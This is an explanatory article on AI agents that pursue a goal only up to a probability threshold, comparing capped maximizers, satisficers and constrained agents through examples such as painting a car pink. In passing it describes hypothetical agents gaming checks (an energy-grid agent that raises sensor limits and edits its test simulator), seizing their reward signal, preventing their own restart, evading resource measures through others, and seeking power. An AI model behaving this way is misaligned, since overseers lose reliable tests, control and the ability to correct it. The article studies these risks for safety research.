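# Goals with a probability threshold: agents that turn to other aims once success is likely

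## Designs that pursue a goal only until it is likely

In some proposed designs, an artificial agent has a goal with a probability threshold. It works on this primary goal until success is likely enough, then turns to a secondary goal, such as using few resources, shutting down, or working on another project. The threshold, usually written θ (theta), is the probability or expected utility that counts as good enough, for example 0.95. Interest in these designs comes mostly from AI safety, where researchers worry that an agent will finish a small job and then keep using resources, without limit, to make success a fraction of a percent more certain.

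The worry is based on expected utility, the standard way of scoring choices under uncertainty. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If utility is the number of paperclips made, a plan with a 90% chance of ten paperclips and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of 9. Tim Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, describes an expected utility maximizer as a theoretical agent that repeatedly works out the consequences of its actions, rates them by its utility function, and performs the action it thinks likely to produce the most utility.

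A maximizer is an agent that picks the available policy with the highest expected utility. A policy is a complete plan for what the agent does in every situation it may meet, rather than a single action. For example, "If the paint runs out, buy more; if the shop is shut, give up" could be part of a policy. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a policy as a sequence of decision rules, one for each time step. In the most general case, each rule gives probabilities for the next action based on the whole history of situations and actions so far.

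*New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that maximizers are a common model of an ideal agent. Problems arise when the utility function leaves out something people care about. MIRI's example is a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Its objective is a proxy that only imperfectly matches what people want.

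### Simon's stopping rule

The idea of settling for good enough is older than AI safety and began as a theory about people. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized economic theory's "economic man", who knows the alternatives, can put a value on every outcome, and computes the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that anybody performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He suggested a simpler model in which the payoff is either 1 for satisfactory or 0 for unsatisfactory, and the person looks for an alternative with a payoff of 1.

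Simon's main example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both get a payoff of 1, which may seem wrong, since a rational seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's first answer is that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller therefore needs a rule for when to stop looking, and the acceptance price provides one. Computing the ideal acceptance price would require nearly complete information about future offers, so Simon's seller instead starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it.

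Chess players do much the same. A player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying whether another move also mates. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but looking only for a clearly won position meant examining fewer than 100.

In 1956, Simon called this "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". In *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since then, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) identify two elements: an aspiration level, which separates acceptable alternatives from unacceptable ones, and a search. In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

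AI designs keep the aspiration level from Simon's rule but differ from it in three ways. Simon's rule requires an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so it uses no probabilities, while the AI versions require only success with probability θ. Simon's rule also selects the first satisfactory alternative found, so the choice depends partly on the order of search, which the AI versions often don't specify. The most important difference is the reason for stopping. Simon's seller stops because the seller cannot know or compute enough to do better, whereas a designer of AI may want the agent to stop even when continuing would be easy.

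The long argument in economics over whether satisficing is rational doesn't carry over very well to the safety question, which is about what happens to everyone other than the chooser. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing typically loses to optimization where all the options and probabilities are known, and can win where nobody can determine the best option. Both findings are about how well the chooser does.

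### Four designs

"Satisficer" has meant several things in the AI literature, and some disputes about thresholds arise because people are using different definitions. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one long exchange ended with both sides agreeing that they had been defining different agents. To avoid that confusion, the rules below are written in terms of a policy π, utility U, the expected utility E[U | π] of following π, and the probability P(G | π) that the primary goal G succeeds under π.

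**The capped maximizer** has its limit inside the utility function:

> choose the π that maximizes E[min(U, c) | π]

Utility stops rising at the level c. If the job is to paint a car pink and c is one car, the capped utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a utility that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so this agent maximizes P(G | π). The cap limits how much the agent tries to achieve, but the rule has no threshold θ to limit how sure it tries to be. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, uses the same example to show that the agent still ranks a policy with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance.

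**The satisficer** applies its limit to the expected utility of the whole policy:

> accept any π with E[U | π] ≥ θ

This is the definition in Arbital's *Other-izing*, and for a utility of 1 or 0 it becomes P(G | π) ≥ θ. Simon had already noted that such a test is mathematically convenient. In linear programming, a standard method of planning under constraints, a minimum payoff is one more inequality for the plan to satisfy, and once a plan satisfies it, the planner doesn't have to check whether a better one exists.

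When utility can be large, it matters whether the limit applies to each outcome's utility (inside the average) or to the average itself (outside). Armstrong's satisficer has a utility equal to the number of paperclips and a target of 9, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having built ten. One commenter pointed out that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would also meet the target, since its expected value is 10. An agent with utility capped at nine paperclips would assign that gamble almost no expected utility. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) suggest, as a rule of thumb, applying the utility function inside the average when each single outcome matters and outside when only the average over many rounds matters. The limit therefore seems to belong inside the average when the task is to paint one car once.

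A threshold on expected utility also combines the amount achieved and the confidence of achieving it into a single number. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), which studies repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, separates the two. It uses "satisfaction" for a reward above a set level and "sufficiency" for enough confidence of getting it.

**The constrained agent** uses the threshold as an entry requirement and then optimizes something else:

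> among all π with P(G | π) ≥ θ, choose the one that maximizes S(π)

Here S scores the secondary goal, and could be the negative of the resources used. Engineers are already working on agents of this kind. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe a warehouse vehicle that must have at least a set probability of reaching a loading dock without hitting a worker, while using as little battery as possible. When no policy can reach the required probability, their agent prioritizes raising the probability.

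Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study an ordering that covers both situations. It clips the primary value at the threshold and compares policies on the clipped value, so the secondary value, S, decides only between policies that tie. The agent fully maximizes S among those policies.

**The live switch** keeps an eye on the probability as it goes along:

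> at each moment t, compute pₜ, the probability of G given everything seen and done so far
>
> while pₜ < θ, act to make G as likely as possible
>
> when pₜ ≥ θ, act to maximize S

In a comment under Armstrong's post, Tyler described a version whose secondary goal is to do nothing. This agent would "maximise until some specified criterion is satisfied" and then stop.

The constrained agent and the live switch are easy to confuse. Vamplew and colleagues write of satisficing agents that "switch emphasis between objectives" after reaching a suitable return, which could describe either. The constrained agent uses one ranking of whole policies throughout, so it considers resources when it chooses the paint. The live switch starts with a ranking that gives resources no weight, then changes to one that gives the car no weight. Its behaviour still counts as a policy, since a policy may depend on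 history, but that policy need not be the best under either ranking.

Ranking whole policies makes training harder in practice. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on rewards, often relies on the Bellman equation. This equation values each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best that can follow. Tercan and Prabhu note that it fails for thresholded orderings. Vamplew and colleagues explain that it fails for non-linear utilities in general because the rewards no longer simply add up, so the agent may need to keep a record of what it has already received. With a threshold, the value of the next reward depends on how close the agent already is to having enough. Tercan and Prabhu found that the usual step-by-step methods fail on a common kind of task, very close to the kind these designs are for, in which the primary objective is to reach a goal and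 the secondary objectives concern the route.

### Painting one car pink

Suppose an agent has the job of painting one car pink, with θ = 0.95, and that only three plans are open to it.

| Plan | What the agent does | Probability of a pink car | Resources used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paints the car and stops | 0.96 | 1 unit |
| B | Paints it, with spare cars and repeated checks | 0.999 | 1,000 units |
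| C | Builds a separate maximizer to see to it | 0.99999 | 1,000,000 units |

The capped maximizer picks C. C uses 999,000 more units of resources than B and raises the probability of success by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the capped utility doesn't count resources, so the maximizer will use any amount of them to increase that probability.

The satisficer permits all three plans, because all three pass 0.95. The rule doesn't determine which one the agent will carry out, and several of Armstrong's commenters complained that without a tie-breaker the agent isn't fully defined. If it searched as Simon's seller does, it would take whichever of the three it considered first. Arbital adds that the rule also permits pointless failure. A satisficer could use a weighted coin toss to decide what to do, following plan B most of the time and doing nothing just under one time in twenty, and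 still pass.

The constrained agent whose secondary goal is to minimize resource use picks A, because the three probabilities tie when clipped at 0.95 and A uses the fewest resources. Its choice is sensitive to the value of θ. At 0.97, plan A no longer qualifies and the agent uses 1,000 units on B. At 0.9995, only C qualifies. If the agent may also randomize, then at θ = 0.95 it carries out plan A about 99% of the time and otherwise does nothing. This lowers the probability of success to almost exactly 0.95, since an agent that minimizes resource use has no reason to leave a margin.

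Instead of setting a threshold, a designer could penalize resource use by scoring each plan as its probability of success minus λ times the units used. This works if λ is right. The agent picks A if λ is above roughly 0.00004, C if it is below about a billionth, and B in between. But it is hard to know how much a unit of steel or electricity is worth in probability of a pink car. Tercan and Prabhu raise the same objection to weighted sums, because setting the weights takes a lot of knowledge when the quantities are as different as money, time and carbon emissions. People often find it easier to state a threshold, such as "I need to get there in 30 minutes".

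The live switch's behaviour depends on what pₜ assumes about the agent's future conduct, so the table alone doesn't determine it. If pₜ is the chance of success given that the agent keeps doing its best for the car, it is 0.99999 from the start, and the agent turns to saving resources before doing any work on the car. If pₜ is the chance of success given that the agent stops work now, it starts near zero. Only the car counts at this stage, so the agent begins plan C and stops when pₜ passes 0.95. By then it could have used anything up to a million units.

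The designs also differ in how they respond to bad luck. Suppose the 4% risk in plan A is that the spray gun jams, and plan A says to stop if it does. A constrained agent that chose plan A at the start and sticks to it leaves the car unpainted, because the policy's overall 0.96 chance of success already accounted for a jam. An agent with the live switch recomputes the chance of success, finds it near zero, and resumes work. Pan and colleagues keep a constrained agent from stopping too early by requiring its policy to meet the threshold at every state from which some policy still can, so a policy that gave up after a fixable jam would break their rule.

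According to a reply under Armstrong's post, an agent that is also ordered never to let the probability fall below θ again could blind itself or turn itself off, because it never has to lower its estimate if it learns nothing more.

### Where the views divide

The most basic disagreement is over whether a threshold restrains an agent at all. Defenders of thresholds can point to the constrained agent and plan A. Critics can point out that the satisficer's rule permits plan C, and that the agent may maximize a secondary goal. The designer really wants what Arbital calls mild optimization, which is pursuing a goal with deliberately limited effort or search. An agent can pass a threshold test without limiting its effort or search in this way.

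Some researchers would therefore put the limit somewhere else. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution of ordinary actions, often human ones. A range-targeting agent, as in Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers*, must bring expected utility into an interval. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) notes that the satisficer is the special case in which the top of the interval is the highest attainable value. Satiation leaves the decision rule alone and gives an AI so much of what it wants that it has little left to gain by other means. Researchers disagree about whether any of these does better than a plain threshold.

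A threshold may not last. An agent with a live switch at first cares only about the primary goal, so it may not accept a mechanism that will later make it stop caring. An agent that can rewrite itself or build others may not pass the threshold on. Arbital distinguishes between a reflectively consistent decision rule, whose user would approve building a successor with the same rule, and a reflectively stable one, whose user would approve only such successors. An agent that stops at 0.95 may also face competitors that don't stop, and some of them may want the car to be blue. All of this reasoning concerns idealized agents with explicit probabilities, which leaves open whether systems that learn their behaviour from training act like any of the four.

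## The case for stopping at a threshold

Supporters of thresholds want an agent that does its job without going to extremes to make sure it has succeeded. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an agent asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A safe agent would paint the cars without also painting everything else on the chance that some of it is a car.

### What extra certainty is worth

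The capped maximizer always values a gain of δ in the probability of success at δ, no matter how many resources the gain requires. In the pink-car example, each extra unit of resources adds about 0.00004 to the probability between plans A and B, but only about a billionth between plans B and C. The return falls roughly 40,000-fold, yet the maximizer still chooses plan C. Real agents can hardly ever be completely certain, so they can nearly always make success a little more likely. If one more unit of energy always adds a little certainty, the maximizer will use all the energy it can reach.

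With a threshold of 0.95, neither of these gains has any value to the agent, so even a very weak preference for saving resources is enough to make it choose plan A. A designer who relies on a resource penalty instead has to guess how much certainty the agent will be able to gain by using more resources.

The secondary goal can be something other than low resource use. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, gives its agents goals in the form of constraints, which many different plans can meet. One of its researchers argues that SatisfIA should choose among these plans using generic safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the environment, how novel the behaviour is, and how drastically the agent could alter the world. None of these criteria requires anyone to write down human values, which the project's members suspect may be impossible to do safely. People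 have never agreed on their values, and even a correct statement of them might be too complicated to compute with or to check an AI against. The project's working hypotheses are stricter than a threshold. Under them, an advanced AI must not maximize any function of the state or history of the world, which would seem to rule out minimizing resource use too.

### When the objective is slightly wrong

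So far the complaint about plan C is that it wastes resources. More certainty can also do harm if the agent's objective is only a proxy, because the agent is becoming more certain of achieving something that people don't quite want. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example of a world with x happiness and y beauty. Its true value is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The best available world has about 3.32 of each, totaling 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends up with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, the agent has reduced the world's value from 6 to 4.25.

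In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make maximizing safe. In their model, the designer's true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent gets only a fixed proxy for this function. It learns how its environment works, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. Marklund et al. call such objectives "consequentialist".

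They define catastrophe relative to two baseline values. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes, and will probably fall over and lie there. The best expected true reward from a policy this uninformed is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of the world before any AI changes it. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective is much worse, because it can rearrange the whole world to suit that objective. The best expected true reward from an objective chosen in ignorance is the "primordial value", which they expect to be near zero. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety line, V†, set between these two values. Unlike θ, V† is in units of true reward, which the agent can't see.

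Their main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy can contain:

> bits of information about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b)

Here p is the average probability, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that average is highest. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability b. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because most of the safe outcomes a designer could name will be unattainable, so the designer has to list many alternatives.

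Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on the values of V†, b and p. With V† = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for an agent that maintains software, where each outcome is a full history of prompts, data and logs. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might have to include millions or billions of them.

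The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. The paper acknowledges this and proves a version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward. To argue that the bound stays large, it assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, which seems too strong. A group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" could be attainable in almost any environment, even though no single exact history in it is.

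In their example of what could go wrong, which does not depend on the theorem, an agent maintains the code for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent therefore raises the sensor limits, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes.

The authors' remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities. Their limited agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

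> λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ picks at random among the best uninformed policies. The number λ is the optimization pressure, meaning how hard the agent pushes on its objective. With λ near zero the agent does what P₀ does, and as λ grows the proxy counts for more. The authors prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent beats the contemporary value, provided there is some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. This is a fairly weak guarantee. A suitable proxy exists, but the designer may not have found it, and the improvement could be tiny.

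In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) count mistakes instead of bits. They define an optimizer as a rule that takes an amount of power k, a target value function and a starting distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution doesn't change. As k increases, the target's expected value never falls, and in the limit it approaches its maximum as nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring states. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × target value) and rescales. A proxy is catastrophic if optimizing it eventually drives expected human value to its minimum, whatever the optimizer and the starting distribution.

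Cross and colleagues then suppose training guarantees that the agent's values, all between 0 and 1, equal human values in all but a fraction β of a finite number N of states. If people rate some states higher than others but none as perfect, Theorem 4.1 shows that a catastrophic proxy can meet this condition exactly when β is at least 1/N. A single mistake is enough if it gives the worst state a score of 1. If people's ratings take at least three different values and m states are perfect, Theorem 4.2 shows that β must be at least (m + 1)/N, because a catastrophic proxy also has to mark down every perfect state. If 20 of 1,000 states are perfect, for example, it takes at least 21 mistakes. This is mildly encouraging for small jobs like painting a car, where people would be completely happy with many different outcomes.

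Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches:

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn, and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one of the four states, and a maximizer crashes the trains. A weaker optimizer's results depend on the starting probabilities. If the crash starts at 1% and the other states at 33% each, expected human value under the Boltzmann optimizer rises from 0.66 to about 0.81 at k = 10, then falls to about 0.16 at k = 50. If all four states start at 25%, expected value falls from 0.5 as soon as optimization begins. Moderate optimization helps in the first case because the crash starts out unlikely.

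Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. They suggest looking at designs that limit optimization pressure, such as quantilizers.

### The missing premise

Both papers support limiting optimization pressure, but neither shows that a probability threshold limits it. Marklund and colleagues limit how far the agent departs from uninformed behaviour, and Cross and colleagues' model supports limiting k. A threshold instead sets a minimum probability of success, which the agent may exceed by any amount and in any way.

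At the railway junction, an agent that accepts any state it values at 0.9 or more may send both trains straight or crash them. No threshold θ admits the straight route and excludes the crash, because the crash scores higher. A secondary goal of turning as few trains as possible would make the agent choose the straight route. But that depends on the layout of the track, and at another junction going straight could cause the crash.

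Neth's example has the same gap. If the agent only has to bring happiness up to 3.5, it can leave as much as 3.12 of beauty, for nearly the best possible total of 6.62, but it can also let beauty fall to zero.

The argument therefore also requires that some policies that reach θ are safe by human standards and that the secondary goal will select one of them. This is plausible for the pink car. Suppose that one ordinary policy in a hundred resembles plan A and one in a billion resembles plan C. Singling out policies like A takes a KL divergence of about 7 bits from ordinary behaviour, compared with about 30 bits for policies like C. With a threshold of 0.95, a policy like A is acceptable, but the agent doesn't have to choose one.

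A designer could make closeness to ordinary behaviour the secondary goal, so that the agent departs from P₀ only as far as it must to reach θ. If the proxy reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is Marklund and colleagues' limited agent, with λ just high enough to bring the probability of success up to θ. A threshold of this kind limits optimization pressure. How much it helps depends on how much stranger plans must be to gain the last fraction of a percent than to reach the first 95%. If near-certain plans were as common as plans like A, stopping at 0.95 would reduce the pressure very little.

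### Choosing θ

A designer who could see every plan in a table could tell the agent to follow plan A and wouldn't need a threshold. Thresholds are for agents whose plans the designer can't list, so the designer needs some other basis for choosing θ.

The designer can choose θ partly by how bad failure would be. Compared with certain success, an agent that reaches θ gives up at most a fraction 1 − θ of what success is worth, so at 0.95 it gives up at most a twentieth of the value of a pink car. The designer also has to consider what is achievable, because if θ is higher than any plan can reach, the agent never gets to its secondary goal and keeps raising the probability of success, as a maximizer would. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes how this could happen when the people who judge an agent set its threshold by what they believe is achievable, while the agent has to plan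 under the constraints it actually faces.

The quality of the proxy limits how high θ can safely be set. At the railway junction, raising θ from 0.9 to 0.95 leaves the crash as the only acceptable state, so the higher threshold is more dangerous. The point at which a proxy starts to mislead is hard to find. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate it in advance for general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. If they are right, a designer can't set θ just below that point and has to leave a wide margin.

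Neth considers a different stopping rule, "chill optimization", in which people stop the agent when things start getting worse. This rule has the advantage of tracking true value, whereas an agent with a threshold stops when its own estimate of success on the proxy is high enough. But the rule works only if people notice the decline, which may come late or have another cause, and if the agent lets them switch it off.

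Reward models learn to score a language model's responses from comparisons of pairs of responses. Earlier experiments had found that optimizing a model against these scores first improves its responses and eventually makes them worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a budget for how far the optimized model should move from the original, measured by KL divergence. This budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the achievable improvement grows with the square root of that logarithm.

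In a test of the relationship with M, a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges, and smaller proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement closely followed the predicted curve. Leaving constants aside, 500 times as much data supports only about twice the budget and 40% more improvement, so a designer can't expect to overcome the limit by collecting more comparisons. To set θ from such a budget, the designer would also need to know how common successful policies are in ordinary behaviour.

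### When the last percent matters

A threshold of 0.95 suits a job whose failure does little harm. Suppose that agents run 100 nuclear reactors, and that success at each reactor means a year without a serious accident. At θ = 0.95 the designer would accept an average of five accidents a year. Raising the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.99999, the same gain that separates plan B from plan C, would reduce the average from one accident every ten years to one every thousand. An agent with a threshold of 0.999 would give that improvement no value.

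Reactor regulators do use thresholds, but very strict ones. An OECD document on safety margins describes acceptance criteria conservative enough to make the probability of failure negligible. A designer who followed this example might set θ at 0.99999. If only extreme plans were that reliable, the agent would have to use one. The threshold would therefore restrain the agent least in the jobs where failure is worst.

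The problem remains when the job is divided into parts. According to the *Position Paper on Safety Goals* (2011) from MDEP, a group of reactor regulators, high-level safety goals have to become lower-level targets for design and operation. If 20 independent tasks must all succeed and each has a 0.95 chance, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time. To reach 0.95 overall, each task needs a chance of about 0.997.

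A designer could also swap the two goals, setting a threshold for electricity output and making safety the secondary goal. Extra safety would then always have value, but the agent would be maximizing a measure of safety, including any mistakes in that measure. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method for language models that does the opposite, maximizing helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. In one test it beat the best earlier method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by the language model GPT-4. The method gives no credit for making a response safer once it passes the harmlessness threshold, so the threshold has to be strict enough.

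## The case that a threshold does not restrain the agent

Critics of thresholds agree that plan A is better than plan C, but doubt that a threshold will get an agent to choose plan A. One of their arguments is an objection to capped utility, and putting the threshold on probability instead mostly resolves it. The others are about what the agent does with the freedom a threshold leaves it, and are harder to answer.

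### Endless checking

In *Is the Default Outcome Doom?*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a factory AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. The AI keeps making paperclips after it reaches a million. All its evidence of success comes from imperfect sensors, so if it reasons well, it never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. Making more paperclips lets it raise the probability of success slightly without sacrificing anything it values.

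Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips stops the AI from making extra ones, but it can still keep working. It can recount them, inspect each one again, and build more computers to look for some obscure way in which it might have gone wrong, such as having hallucinated the whole batch. A wider target, anywhere from 999,000 to 1,001,000, has the same problem, because the AI can never be certain of having hit it.

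Suppose that after its first count the AI puts the chance of an error at one in 1,000, and that each recount catches nine-tenths of any remaining error in time to fix it. The first recount then adds 0.0009 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.00009, and the twentieth adds about 10⁻²². Stopping adds nothing, so the AI never stops. In practice, recounts with the same camera would soon stop helping, because they would share its faults. That makes matters worse, since the AI would then have reason to acquire new cameras and computers, and factories to make them.

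A deadline helps a little, because a recount has value only while the AI can still act on the result. If the goal is to have a million paperclips by noon, a recount at one o'clock can't make success more likely. But before noon, the AI still has reason to use every resource it can get.

An agent can keep guarding its success, much as it can keep checking it. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is reward and which seizes control of its own reward signal. Even then, it can always add another backup system to protect the signal.

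A threshold on probability removes the incentive to recount, because an AI that has already passed the threshold gains nothing by it. Arbital objects to capped utility for the same reason as Bostrom, but accepts that a 0.95 rule "would at least permit mild optimization".

The threshold has to apply to the probability, though, and a designer could easily apply it to the utility function by mistake. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that an agent that wants its utility to exceed some level is maximizing a second utility function, equal to 1 above that level and 0 otherwise. This agent is the capped maximizer again, so it keeps checking. An AI that has to be certain its estimate of 0.95 is correct will also keep checking that estimate, because it could always have made a mistake in the calculation. To get the benefit of a threshold, the designer has to let the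 AI act on its current estimate, even though the estimate may be wrong.

The threshold also restrains the agent less when the goal has to last a long time, just as it does when the job has many parts. If the car has to stay pink for 100 years with probability 0.95, the agent must cut the yearly risk to the paint to about 0.05%, and that could take a lot of guarding.

### Any acceptable plan will do

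Bostrom considers an AI that stops looking as soon as it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. He supposes that the first plan it thinks of is the one that maximizes the probability of success. This plan passes the test, so the AI stops searching and carries it out, still turning the galaxy into paperclip infrastructure.

Simon's house seller could safely take the first acceptable offer because the offers come from ordinary buyers. An AI's candidate plans may not come from such an ordinary source. According to Arbital, at many steps in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. Taking the top option may even be the simplest instruction for a program that can rank its options.

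Stuart Armstrong warned that satisficers might turn themselves into maximizers, but he later came to think that their undefined behaviour was the more basic problem. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of at least 0.5, and pressing a button will make a paperclip, which is enough. The agent would satisfy the rule equally well if it only pressed the button, or if it first wrote an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction or sent out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese.

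Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong gives a probability that a satisficer would do something extreme. John Danaher, who summarized Bostrom's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, says he doesn't know what to make of it. He writes that outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable once an AI is advanced enough. His uncertainty seems fair, since the argument shows only that nothing rules out the extreme plan.

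The obvious reply is to specify the secondary goal, which turns the satisficer into a constrained agent. *Defining a limited satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) collects ideas for doing this. One is to have the AI look for variables that people may care about and that its plan would push to extreme values. Another is to give it imaginary destructive powers, with no penalty for using them, and see whether it would. A third is to have it define a measure of optimization power that doesn't refer to any other goal, and keep its own score low.

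Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to define low impact in general. They want a powerful AI to leave most of the world as it was, even if its goal is simple or dangerous. If they succeeded, a designer could use the same secondary goal for painting cars and for making paperclips.

### A secondary goal without a limit

Specifying a secondary goal creates a problem of its own if the agent can always achieve more of it. Suppose that the agent has to paint the car, with θ = 0.95, and that its secondary goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It has three plans:

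| Plan | Probability of a pink car | Digits of pi |
|---|---|---|
| Use its own computer | 0.99 | 10¹² |
| Cover a county with data centres | 0.96 | 10²⁰ |
| Cover the whole country | 0.90 | 10²¹ |

The agent covers the county. The threshold excludes the third plan only because that plan endangers the car, and the agent would cover the country if it found a way to do so and still get the car painted.

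If the agent may randomize, the threshold doesn't exclude even the third plan. The agent does best by covering the country with probability 4/9 and using its own computer otherwise, which brings the probability of a pink car to exactly 0.95. It acts as if it were maximizing the number of digits plus a bonus of about 10²² digits for a pink car. If all three plans passed the threshold easily, the bonus would be zero and the agent would simply maximize digits. Either way, θ limits how far the agent will lower the probability of a pink car to get more digits, but it doesn't limit what the agent will take from other people.

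A designer can avoid this example by choosing a secondary goal with a natural limit, such as shutting down or using few resources, since resource use cannot fall below zero. But an agent that minimizes resource use is still a maximizer, and it will fully exploit any flaw in the measure. If the measure counts only the electricity that the agent draws itself, the agent has reason to persuade a neighbour to run its machines for it. Arbital likewise warns that an agent with a low-impact goal would try to drive its impact as close to zero as it could, so even a subtle flaw in the measure might lead to strange behaviour.

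Making shutdown the secondary goal has a similar difficulty. If the agent maximizes the probability that it stays off, it has reason to make sure that nobody can ever restart it, which is the same problem as in Bostrom's paperclip example.

The designer could give the secondary goal a threshold too, and accept any plan that has at least a 0.95 chance of success and uses no more than two units of resources. But then the goals again don't determine which of the remaining plans the agent chooses. A third goal could settle that choice, but it would need a limit as well. However long the list gets, it has to end with either a goal that the agent maximizes or an arbitrary choice.

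An arbitrary choice is harmless if every plan left on the list resembles plan A, so the risk depends largely on how many dangerous plans the earlier tests remove. Arbital recommends combining partial protections: a small and clearly achievable goal, a penalty for impact, and mild optimization of both. Mild optimization would keep the agent from optimizing so hard that the impact measure fails, but Arbital doesn't claim to have a method for building it.

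### Turner's counting argument

Alex Turner tried to show that extreme plans are likely, not just possible. In a 2021 post on his site, TurnTrout, he argued that satisficers tend to seek power, meaning that they tend to stay active and keep many outcomes within reach. An earlier paper by Turner and colleagues had argued this for agents that choose optimally. The post extends the argument to any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing one of its inputs, such as the utility function, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

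*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Surviving gives him more power in Turner's sense because it leads to two possible outcomes, while dying is only one.

Take a utility function that gives the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these values. Turner's satisficer picks uniformly at random from the outcomes whose value passes its threshold, which gives these results:

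| Death | Cherry | Apple | Chance of surviving, threshold 7 | Chance of surviving, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 passes, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer and survives in four of the six cases. With a threshold of 4, two outcomes pass, and the satisficer survives half the time in four cases and always in the other two. Its average chance of surviving is still two-thirds, so lowering the threshold has not made it less likely to survive.

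The general proof works by swapping values. In the first row, an agent with a threshold of 7 chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry gives the third row, and swapping those of death and the apple gives the last. The agent survives in both. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fifth and the fourth, respectively. All four resulting rows are different, so the rows in which the agent survives outnumber those in which it chooses death by at least two to one.

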